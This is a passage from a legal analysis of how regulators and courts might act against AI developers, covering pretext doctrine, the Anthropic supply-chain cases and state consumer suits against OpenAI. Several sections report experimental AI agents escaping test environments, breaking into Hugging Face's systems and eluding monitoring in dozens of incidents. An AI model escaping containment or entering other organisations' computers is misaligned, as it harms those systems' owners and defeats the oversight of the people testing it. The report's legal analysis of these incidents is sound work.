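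The privacy agency can largely avoid this rule by suing in an ordinary court, where a judge decides whether the developer broke the law and what the remedy should be. Even an agency that starts a case before its own tribunal has some protection. Standard Oil of California claimed that the Federal Trade Commission had accused it of breaking competition law because politicians wanted someone to blame for petrol shortages. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the company could not challenge the accusation in court until the commission had made a final order.

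If the privacy agency does issue its own final order, the email leaves it with an awkward choice about which reason to give. If the order mentions only privacy, but the file shows that nobody at the agency cared about the medical messages, the developer can call the reason contrived. If the order openly relies on the model's danger, the developer can object that Congress never told a privacy agency to consider it, and courts set aside decisions that rest on factors Congress did not intend an agency to consider.

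The agency is safest if its privacy reason is true and its remedy matches the breach. A court would probably uphold an order to delete the messages and retrain any model that learned from them. An order to stop all training would look suspicious if the messages made up a thousandth of the data, because a regulator concerned only about privacy would have little reason to issue it.

### Punishing a company for what it says

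In the United States, motive matters most when officials use an otherwise lawful power to punish someone for speech. Under the usual test, the person must first show that protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. Officials can still win by proving that they would have acted the same way without the speech.

The test is harder to meet when police have probable cause. Police arrested Russell Bartlett at a winter sports festival in Alaska after he refused to talk to one officer and later argued with another. According to Bartlett, the first officer then told him that he must now wish he had talked. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that his retaliation claim failed because the police had probable cause to arrest him. It allowed an exception for people with objective evidence that police do not usually arrest others for the same thing, such as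 a critic of the police arrested for jaywalking at a junction where jaywalking is common.

*Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) made the exception easier to use. Sylvia Gonzalez, a city councillor in Texas, had organised a petition against the city manager. After the petition turned up among her papers at a meeting, police arrested her under a law against tampering with government records. She searched ten years of local records and found nobody charged over anything similar. The Supreme Court said that this kind of evidence could count, even though she could not identify anyone who had done the same thing without being arrested.

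Both rulings concern arrests, and the Court defended the strict rule in *Nieves* partly because police have to make split-second decisions. That reason does not apply to a regulator who spends a year preparing a case. However, the Court had already applied a similar rule in *Hartman v. Moore* (2006) to postal inspectors accused of bringing about a criminal prosecution in retaliation for a businessman's lobbying. The businessman had to prove that there was no probable cause. It is less settled whether that rule also protects an agency bringing a civil suit.

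*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applies more directly to regulators. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which was investigating insurance sold through the gun-rights group. Some of those policies broke New York law. The association alleged that Vullo told executives at the insurer Lloyd's she would overlook its other technical breaches if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. She could enforce insurance law against actual breaches, but she could not use it to make insurers punish the association for its views. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

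The exact wording of the email matters for the AI developer. A message about stopping a training run concerns the company's conduct. If the head of enforcement had instead written that the company needed to learn not to attack her agency in the press, the developer would have a serious claim despite the proven breach. The claim would be stronger still if she had offered to drop the case in return for silence.

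The developer might argue that training a model is speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) raises a related possibility, that language models are in a sense built out of expression, but takes no position on it. Even if a court accepted the idea, the agency could reply that it feared what the model might do, regardless of the opinions that went into making it.

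### Anthropic and the supply-chain label

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic brought cases in two federal courts that involved several of these rules. The dispute was over whether officials had used a national-security power to punish a critic. They had not based their action on any proven breach of law by Anthropic, so there was no peripheral violation.

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on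 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and said that no military contractor could do business with the company.

The formal decision followed on 3 March and relied on two procurement laws. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Anthropic therefore had to go to two courts. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the litigation. The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Anthropic challenged its use in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals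 court in Washington, can hear challenges under it.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026) quotes her view that the record strongly suggested the stated reasons "were pretextual" and the real motive was unlawful retaliation. In the order, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she also found that the department had ignored safeguards that Congress required, including a duty to consider less intrusive measures.

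She issued her final ruling on 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By then the government had produced its file, and its whole rationale for the designation was in a four-page memorandum. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, finished writing it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly poison a future version.

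The officials' conduct at the time also counted against them. By threatening to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth treated Claude as essential to national security only days before he called it a risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The email was not in the official file, but Judge Lin admitted it as evidence of pretext and said that she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

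The judge ruled for Anthropic on several grounds. Under the older law, a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. Under *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the department's explanation did not match how it had made the decision. On free speech, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same steps, not just that it could have, if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the argument became public. Citing *Vullo*, she also rejected the government's claim that a dispute over business terms could not involve speech.

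Earlier in 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Judge Lin's, had upheld a presidential order on federal labour unions despite hostile remarks in an accompanying sheet of talking points, finding that the government would have issued the order anyway. Judge Lin's ruling distinguished that case because the hostility towards Anthropic appeared in the challenged measures themselves. An internal email about a training run looks more like the talking points, so the comparison helps the privacy agency, particularly if the agency can show that it regularly sues over broken privacy promises.

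The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny the government its use, even without a bad motive. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, so it fell within the definition even if its intentions were good. The majority agreed that the company's campaigning on AI safety was protected speech, but held that the department had excluded it for refusing a contract term. In an April order, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the same three judges had already described that refusal as the impetus for the department's decision.

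Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deceptive acts of subversion, and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would now have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

The two courts applied different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the older law. But they disagree about why the government acted, perhaps partly because they reviewed different measures. Judge Lin reviewed a ban covering every federal agency and a boycott by military contractors, neither of which was needed to end a contract dispute. The D.C. Circuit considered only the department's decision to remove Claude from its own supply chain, which is easier to explain as a response to the terms Anthropic refused.

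Both rulings could still change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against the preliminary injunction was on hold pending the D.C. Circuit's decision. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)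 reported on the day of that decision that Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect, so the label was still blocked under one law but applied under the other.

The D.C. Circuit's approach is better for the privacy agency, since a judge who accepts that it acted because of the broken promise may not look much further. A judge who follows Judge Lin will ask when the agency first worried about privacy, whether its reasons changed, and whether it would have sued a less outspoken company.

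### TikTok and the reason that was enough

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows what can happen when the government has one safe reason for a law and one contested one. Congress had passed a law that would in effect ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government argued that China could use the app to collect data on some 170 million American users and to secretly manipulate what they saw. The second reason was legally risky because a law aimed at the content of speech normally faces the strictest constitutional test.

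The Supreme Court upheld the law without relying on the second reason, the worry about manipulation. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, found that the concern about data collection had nothing to do with content, and applied a less demanding test. TikTok argued that the worry about manipulation tainted the whole law, but the justices concluded that, on the evidence before them, Congress would have passed it because of data collection alone. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch said he was glad the Court had not endorsed the government's case about covert manipulation.

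The privacy agency could also argue that it would have sued over the medical messages whatever its head of enforcement hoped to achieve. But the comparison with *TikTok* is imperfect, because courts are reluctant to examine the motives of a legislature with hundreds of members, and Congress had openly debated TikTok's data collection. The agency has a single head of enforcement, and she wrote down a different aim. To argue this convincingly, the agency would need evidence such as earlier cases against ordinary companies over similar promises. If it had never brought one, a judge would have less reason to believe that it would have brought this one anyway.

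### Europe

European courts ask more directly what an official was trying to do. EU law lets the Court of Justice annul a decision by an EU institution for misuse of powers. In *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on certain hormones in livestock, the Court described this as acting solely or mainly to achieve an end other than the stated one, or to evade a procedure the treaty lays down. Challengers need objective, relevant and consistent evidence, and most fail. One succeeded in *Giuffrida v. Council* (1976). The Court found that the Council of the EU had held a competition for a senior post only to appoint a particular official, and annulled the appointment.

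By that definition, the email would be unusually good evidence, because in it the head of enforcement said the aim was to stop the training run. But national authorities, not EU institutions, enforce most data-protection law in Europe, so the developer would usually have to sue in a national court under national rules. French courts, for example, have long annulled decisions for *détournement de pouvoir*, or misuse of power, but they too need convincing proof of what the official wanted.

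Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits governments from restricting rights for purposes the Convention does not allow. The leading case is *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). Georgian authorities arrested Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister, on charges including abuse of office. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they initially had proper grounds to detain him. Seven months later, officials took him from his cell at night to the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about a former president's finances and another prime minister's death. The Court held by nine votes to eight that getting this information had become the predominant purpose of his detention, and that this violated Article 18.

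The Court explained that governments often have several purposes at once. A hidden purpose breaches Article 18 only if it predominates, and which purpose predominates can change over time. Judges can rely on circumstantial evidence as well as direct proof. In *Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), Russian authorities had jailed the owner of a media group on fraud charges. The judges had a document almost as useful as the email, an agreement endorsed by a government minister that linked the end of the case to the sale of the owner's company to the state-controlled firm Gazprom. The Court found a violation.

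*Yukos v. Russia* (2011) is closer to the case of a company that really has broken a lesser law. Yukos, an oil company, argued that Russia had used tax claims to destroy it and take its assets. The Court found parts of the enforcement unfair and disproportionate, but it accepted that Yukos had run an unlawful tax scheme. It rejected the Article 18 claim for lack of proof. At the time, it required stronger evidence of a hidden purpose than it did after *Merabishvili*.

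Even with the email, the AI developer has a further problem, because Article 18 concerns purposes that the Convention forbids. The Convention allows governments to restrict property in the general interest and speech for public safety, so preventing a catastrophe could be a legitimate purpose even though the privacy statute never mentions catastrophes. The developer would do better to argue that national law gave the agency no basis for pursuing that aim.

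British courts make that argument easier. In *Padfield v. Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords held that a minister must use statutory powers to promote the policy of the Act that grants them. The Court of Appeal applied this principle to television licences in *Congreve v. Home Office* (1976). After the government announced that the price of a colour licence would rise from £12 to £18, thousands of people renewed early at the old price. The Home Office threatened to revoke their licences unless they paid the extra £6. It had a general power to revoke licences, but the court held that it could not use that power to collect money it had no right to demand.

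Officials with mixed motives can also lose in court. In a 1986 case, the Inner London Education Authority had paid for an advertising campaign against government spending limits. It had the power to inform the public, but it also wanted to persuade people to share its view. The judge held the decision unlawful because this second, improper purpose had materially influenced it. Material influence is easier to prove than a main or predominant purpose, and the email would probably be enough to prove it.

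The agency's best answer is that the developer broke the law in a way the agency exists to punish, whereas Mr Congreve had done nothing unlawful. It could also argue that stopping the use of stolen medical messages protects privacy, whatever else it achieves. Under a rule Parliament added in 2015, English judges must also normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the public body's unlawful conduct. A court could therefore uphold a fine that any company would have received, but might overturn an order to halt the entire training run.

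### How the hypothetical fares

The table covers a case in which the breach is real, the agency has no power over dangerous models, and the email mentions only the training run.

| Test | What the developer has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| *Whren* | That there was no valid ground for a search or seizure | The agency wins, but the rule does not directly cover civil suits |
| *Powell* and *Clarke* | Specific facts suggesting that a demand for records had an improper purpose | The developer may get to question officials if the email came before the demand |
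| *Yick Wo*, *Wayte* and *Armstrong* | That the agency spared comparable companies and chose this one on a forbidden ground | The agency wins |
| *Department of Commerce v. New York* | That the agency's stated reason for its own order was contrived | The agency probably wins if its privacy reason is true and the remedy fits the breach |
| *Nieves* and *Gonzalez* | That the agency retaliated against speech and does not usually pursue such breaches | The agency wins, because the email concerns conduct |
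| *Vullo* | That the agency used its powers to coerce or punish speech | The agency wins unless it also tried to silence the company |
| Judge Lin's approach in the Anthropic case | That speech was a substantial reason, after which the agency must prove it would have acted anyway | The agency probably wins, but faces close questions about timing and changing reasons |
| D.C. Circuit's approach in the Anthropic case | That speech, and not conduct, caused the decision | The agency wins |
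| *TikTok v. Garland* | That the government would not have acted for its lawful reason alone | The agency wins if it has brought similar privacy cases before |
| EU misuse of powers | That the main purpose was a different one | The developer has a strong case, but only against an EU institution |
| Article 18 and *Merabishvili* | That the predominant purpose was one the Convention does not allow | The agency probably wins, because public safety can be a legitimate purpose |
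| British improper-purpose rule | That an improper purpose materially influenced the decision | The developer has its best chance, but an ordinary fine may survive |

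## Consumer-protection cases against AI developers

In 2026 at least ten US states sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, under their consumer-protection laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer and competition agency, also began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the states' claims concern what ChatGPT told children and other vulnerable people. Others concern AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) that had broken into other organisations' computers. Consumer law appeals to officials who worry about catastrophe because it covers almost every business and often lets them win by proving that a company misled people. It is less clear how much a developer would have to change if officials won.

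### Deception and unfairness

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices in commerce. A company deceives consumers if it says or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead people who act reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning it would probably affect their choices. To prove deception, the FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone suffered harm.

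Suppose a developer tells business customers that it tests its agents only on computers cut off from the internet, but its own records show that the computers were online. A bank deciding whether to let those agents into its systems would care whether the claim was true, so the FTC could win without showing that the agents were dangerous. The FTC would have more trouble with a slogan such as "we take safety seriously", because courts call such vague boasts puffery and assume that reasonable people do not rely on them.

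A practice can be unfair without a misleading statement. Under a definition Congress adopted in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC can use established public policy as supporting evidence, but not as the main basis for a case. Unfairness cases come closer to the core harm than deception cases do, because the two sides have to argue about how much injury the company's conduct may cause.

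The states have similar laws. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI uses a definition of deception much like the federal one and the same three elements of unfairness. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. California prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the ban covers unlawful practices, the state's attorney general can base a case on a breach of almost any other law. Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness.

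State attorneys general can also get money from companies more easily than the FTC can. They can generally seek penalties for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot do. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of winning refunds directly in court.

### Whether a small chance of catastrophe can be unfair

A practice can be legally unfair if it is likely to cause injury, even if it hasn't yet, so an official could try to bring an unfairness case against a developer whose model has, say, a half-percent chance of causing a catastrophe. In a case about a medical laboratory, the FTC once read "likely" in a way that might allow this.

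An employee of LabMD, a cancer-testing company in Atlanta, installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. A security firm found the file, but the FTC had no evidence that anyone had used it to steal a patient's identity. In 2015 the agency's own administrative judge dismissed the case. He thought "likely" harm meant probable harm, and the FTC's lawyers had shown only that harm was possible. The commissioners reversed his decision in July 2016. They thought a significant risk was enough, and that a practice could be unfair if the potential injury was large, even if its probability was low.

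The commissioners drew on *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot petrol when a driver removed the fuel cap. The FTC knew of one death and eleven burn injuries among some 1.3 million tractors, and still found it unfair that the company had not warned its customers properly. The chance of injury from any one tractor was tiny, which makes the case look like a useful precedent for AI. But an official who fears a single catastrophe has no record of injuries to show a court, whereas the tractors had already injured people and, with so many in use, could be expected to injure more.

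LabMD appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In November 2016 the court suspended the FTC's order during the appeal and said it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. Its final decision in June 2018 left that question open. The court assumed that LabMD's careless security was unfair but set aside the order because it was too vague. It also said that a finding of unfairness must rest on a well-established legal policy, such as one in a statute or the common law of negligence.

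An official who sued over the half-percent chance could therefore rely on the commissioners' reasoning but little else. The Eleventh Circuit's 2016 ruling does not bind other courts, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and few people would call a half-percent chance likely.

The official would do better on some of the other elements. People cannot reasonably avoid an engineered pandemic. The developer might also fail to shift the blame to whoever misused its model. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), fraudsters had used a company's online service to create cheques drawn on strangers' bank accounts. The Ninth Circuit held that the company had caused the injury, although other people committed the fraud and many victims had never dealt with the company. The official would find it harder to show that the harm outweighs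 the benefits. The developer could point to uses in medicine, research and business that people already value. To compare these with a possible catastrophe, the judge would have to settle on a probability that experts dispute.

A plaintiff has a stronger case against an AI developer if she sues over a harm smaller than catastrophe, such as unauthorised access to computers. If the developer's agents have repeatedly escaped from tests and broken into computers, another break-in may be likely in the ordinary sense of the word. The computers' owners may be unable to prevent it, and the claim rests on established policy because unauthorised access is already a crime. The plaintiff could therefore win without asking the court to predict a catastrophe, but the court's decision and any order would have to address break-ins.

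### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The state alleged that they had advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it gave people false or dangerous information. It also blamed the chatbot for encouraging suicides, helping killers and making teenagers dependent on it. OpenAI answered that its products had protections for minors, including parental controls and a tool that estimates users' ages, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

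Florida mentioned human extinction in its case against OpenAI but relied little on it. In claiming that ChatGPT is a defectively designed product, the state argued that OpenAI's leaders knew of potential harms including, by their own account, extinction, and released the chatbot anyway. It then turned to what it called more immediate dangers, such as advice on self-harm. In its main unfairness claim, Florida instead alleged that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, in breach of federal privacy rules that Florida's consumer law lets the state rely on.

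The relief Florida sought in June was also conventional. The state wanted OpenAI to stop collecting young children's data without consent, stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and start warning about them. It also asked for penalties, damages and an end to what it called a public nuisance, an old legal claim over harm to the community. It did not specifically ask the court to stop OpenAI from training new models. The privacy group EPIC welcomed the suit in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), treating it as proof that "No law has an AI exemption."

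The suit over alleged deaths and injuries in Florida was probably ordinary enforcement, even if some of the officials involved also feared that AI could cause human extinction. A consumer-protection office could be expected to sue over such harms whatever it thought about the long-term danger of AI.

### The states turn to escaped agents

In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter issued by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They wrote that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, but did not name a specific statute.

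The letter demanded that OpenAI preserve eleven categories of records, covering the intrusion, earlier incidents and staff concerns about testing. It also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking, until the company showed it could run them in a controlled way.

The attorneys general could not enforce the last demand by letter. They would have had to prove a violation in court to get a binding order. The demand resembled a licensing rule, since OpenAI could not run the tests until it had shown they were safe, but no consumer law gave the attorneys general power to license AI research. The demand for records had more legal force, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects to be sued.

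The demand was closely related to the danger, but obeying it could have made OpenAI's models less safe. Developers run hacking tests partly to learn what a model can do before they release it, so a company that stopped testing but kept training would know less about its own models. The attorneys general did allow for controlled tests, and a short pause to repair a leaky test environment seems reasonable. A long pause would be harder to defend unless the company also stopped making its models more capable.

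On 24 August, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Marshall said the incident showed that people's worst fears about AI "are not just theoretical". A company might cite that remark to argue that the state's real concern lay outside consumer law. The argument would probably fail, because the subpoena concerns the incident that gave rise to the suspected consumer-law violation.

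The FTC also opened an investigation during the summer. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency confirmed on 30 September that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over risks to consumers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency wanted documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, which cites Axios. Those records could show whether the companies described their testing honestly. The FTC could also learn a good deal from them about how dangerous the models are, even if it never brings a case.

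### Eight states and a threat to civilisation

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They used the same outside lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The eight suits are mainly about ChatGPT. The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented it as safe, especially to parents, when it could encourage suicide, violence and delusions or give dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of making the chatbot flattering and human-like so that people would depend on it, and of using children's data without proper consent. Bernard and Hendrix compare these claims with the states' earlier cases against Meta.

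The states devote less of their argument to the claims about agents. They allege that OpenAI's agents committed computer crimes and acted deceptively, relying partly on the company's disclosures about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa went furthest by bringing a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A judge who upheld that count might have to regulate how OpenAI tests agents, but would have little reason to do so if only the claims about teenagers succeeded.

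Idaho alleged that the public had suffered irreparable harm, including lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Idaho is treating the threat as an injury people have already suffered. If a court accepted that, Idaho would not have to show that collapse was likely. But a plausible threat is only a risk, so the Eleventh Circuit's objection in LabMD would apply. Idaho can win on the deaths and cyberattacks without proving anything about collapse, so that allegation may matter more to the public than to the judge.

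The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI said it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. It also said it was reviewing cases of "misaligned models" (models that act against their developer's intentions) and had found nothing close to the July incident.

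These suits resemble the Meta cases, which suggests that the states would have sued over children even if no agent had ever escaped. The claims about agents seem to have been added to a kind of case that consumer-protection lawyers already knew how to bring. The suits as a whole are probably not pretextual under the earlier test of whether officials would have acted without their concern about the core harm.

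### Two November suits

On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California over the catastrophic risk itself (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies developing or deploying new models.

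Much of the groups' evidence comes from the companies. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and the company's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. These statements make it awkward for Anthropic to call the fear of catastrophe far-fetched. A 25% chance is also much harder to dismiss as unlikely than a half-percent chance. But Amodei was talking about AI in general, and the groups still have to connect the risk to what each company is doing.

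Unlike a regulator, a private plaintiff can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. The state's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation could meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission. The groups may be able to use that ruling, although the companies could reply that some of these groups diverted no staff time because campaigning against AI is their normal work.

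California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later under the same law and for public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on how the company tests its models. OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled its experiments and constantly oversaw them. Bonta alleges that it deliberately removed safeguards during tests, ignored its own policies and, in the weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face, missed signs that they were escaping.

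Of the government suits, this one is closest to the false safety claim described at the start of this report. The alleged lies are about containment, and a containment failure is also how a system might someday escape permanently. Bonta made this connection by quoting a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He can win by showing that OpenAI's statements about its tests do not match what it did, without proving that the warning is true.

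OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which cites the complaint. That gap alone may not prove deception, because the FTC held in *International Harvester* that pure silence is generally not deceptive. California's case would be much stronger if OpenAI's public statements implied that there were only 27 incidents or that its monitoring was better than it was.

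Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If the case goes ahead, the state will be able to ask a judge to make the company hand over more records. Those records could be one of the suit's most useful results for anyone trying to judge the core risk, although courts often keep them confidential.

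OpenAI replied that California appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. A spokesperson said in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Courts rarely excuse a company because its rivals did the same thing, as *Moog Industries v. FTC* showed. OpenAI may still be able to use the reply to argue that its precautions met industry standards, and a judge could order fewer changes because of its new safeguards.

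The known rulings in these cases have been procedural and have not settled whether OpenAI broke the law. In September a federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had prepared for a dispute over which court should hear the case by expressly giving up any federal claim, even where it relied on federal privacy rules.

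### What penalties could do

The penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. If the judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If the judge counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $5bn.

Courts sometimes count each deceptive communication, such as a brochure, as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302m in penalties calculated this way against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. This method produces large penalties when a company deceives many customers, but it does not work as well for a dangerous experiment that nobody outside the company knows about.

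Florida puts OpenAI's value at over $850bn, so even a $5bn penalty would be about 0.6% of that. OpenAI would not ignore such a penalty, but could treat it as a cost of staying ahead of its rivals. It could also avoid further penalties for deception by making fewer safety claims. An official who wants to change how OpenAI builds models will therefore care more about what the court orders the company to do than about the size of the penalty.

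### How closely an order must fit the violation

When a company breaks the law, a court or the FTC can ban more than the exact violation. Lawyers call these broader limits fencing-in relief, and the Supreme Court repeatedly let the FTC impose them in the 1950s and 1960s. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), a television advertisement appeared to show a shaving cream softening sandpaper enough to shave it, but the "sandpaper" was sand on plexiglass. The Court upheld an order against similar undisclosed tricks in the company's advertisements for any product.

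Broader limits must be reasonably related to the violation. Courts accept wider orders when the violation was serious or deliberate, when the company has broken the law before, and when it could easily repeat the violation with another product. By that reasoning, if OpenAI had lied about how it tested one model, a judge could forbid it to lie about testing any model. Forbidding it to train its next model would go much further than the order in *Colgate-Palmolive*, where the company could still make and sell shaving cream.

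An FTC order must also be specific enough for a court to enforce. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a data-security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, but the Eleventh Circuit held in 2018 that the order was unenforceable. The court reasoned that if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, each side would call experts to say what a reasonable programme required, and the judge would have to design one during a contempt hearing. The FTC has since written more detailed security orders.

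An order to "develop AI safely" would be too vague for a judge to enforce. A judge could enforce a specific order, such as one that bans hacking tests on any system with an internet connection or requires a person to watch certain tests and be able to stop them. But whoever writes the order has to know which precautions work. If they choose the wrong ones, or the precautions go out of date within months, a developer can comply fully and still be dangerous.

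The table applies these two requirements to the main kinds of claim.

| What the state proves | An order that would fit | Effect on training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that a chatbot is safe for teenagers | Stop the claims, warn parents, restrict features for minors | Little or none |
| Collecting children's data without consent | Get consent and delete the data, and perhaps the models built on it | Training on other data can continue |
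| False claims about how the company tests agents | Stop the claims and keep records that officials can check | None, if the company drops the claims |
| Agents breaking into other computers during tests | Ban such tests unless the company isolates and monitors the agents | Some tests stop until the company fixes its safeguards |

Iowa and California have the best chance of changing how OpenAI handles dangerous models because both are challenging its testing. The claims about children, which are more numerous, could make ChatGPT safer for teenagers without much affecting the risk of catastrophe.

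### Whether an order could stop training

On 28 September, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that he sought to stop the company from developing models without guardrails from third parties and from offering ChatGPT to minors. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that the stop on new models would last until OpenAI had more safety measures in place.

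The second request follows from the claims Florida made in June, but the first does not, because OpenAI could train a new model without showing it to any teenagers. Florida's consumer law applies to "trade or commerce", which the statute defines as advertising, offering, providing or distributing goods and services, and OpenAI can argue that training an unreleased model is none of these. Florida could answer that OpenAI trains models to sell them, and that the state had accused the company from the start of releasing products without enough safety testing.

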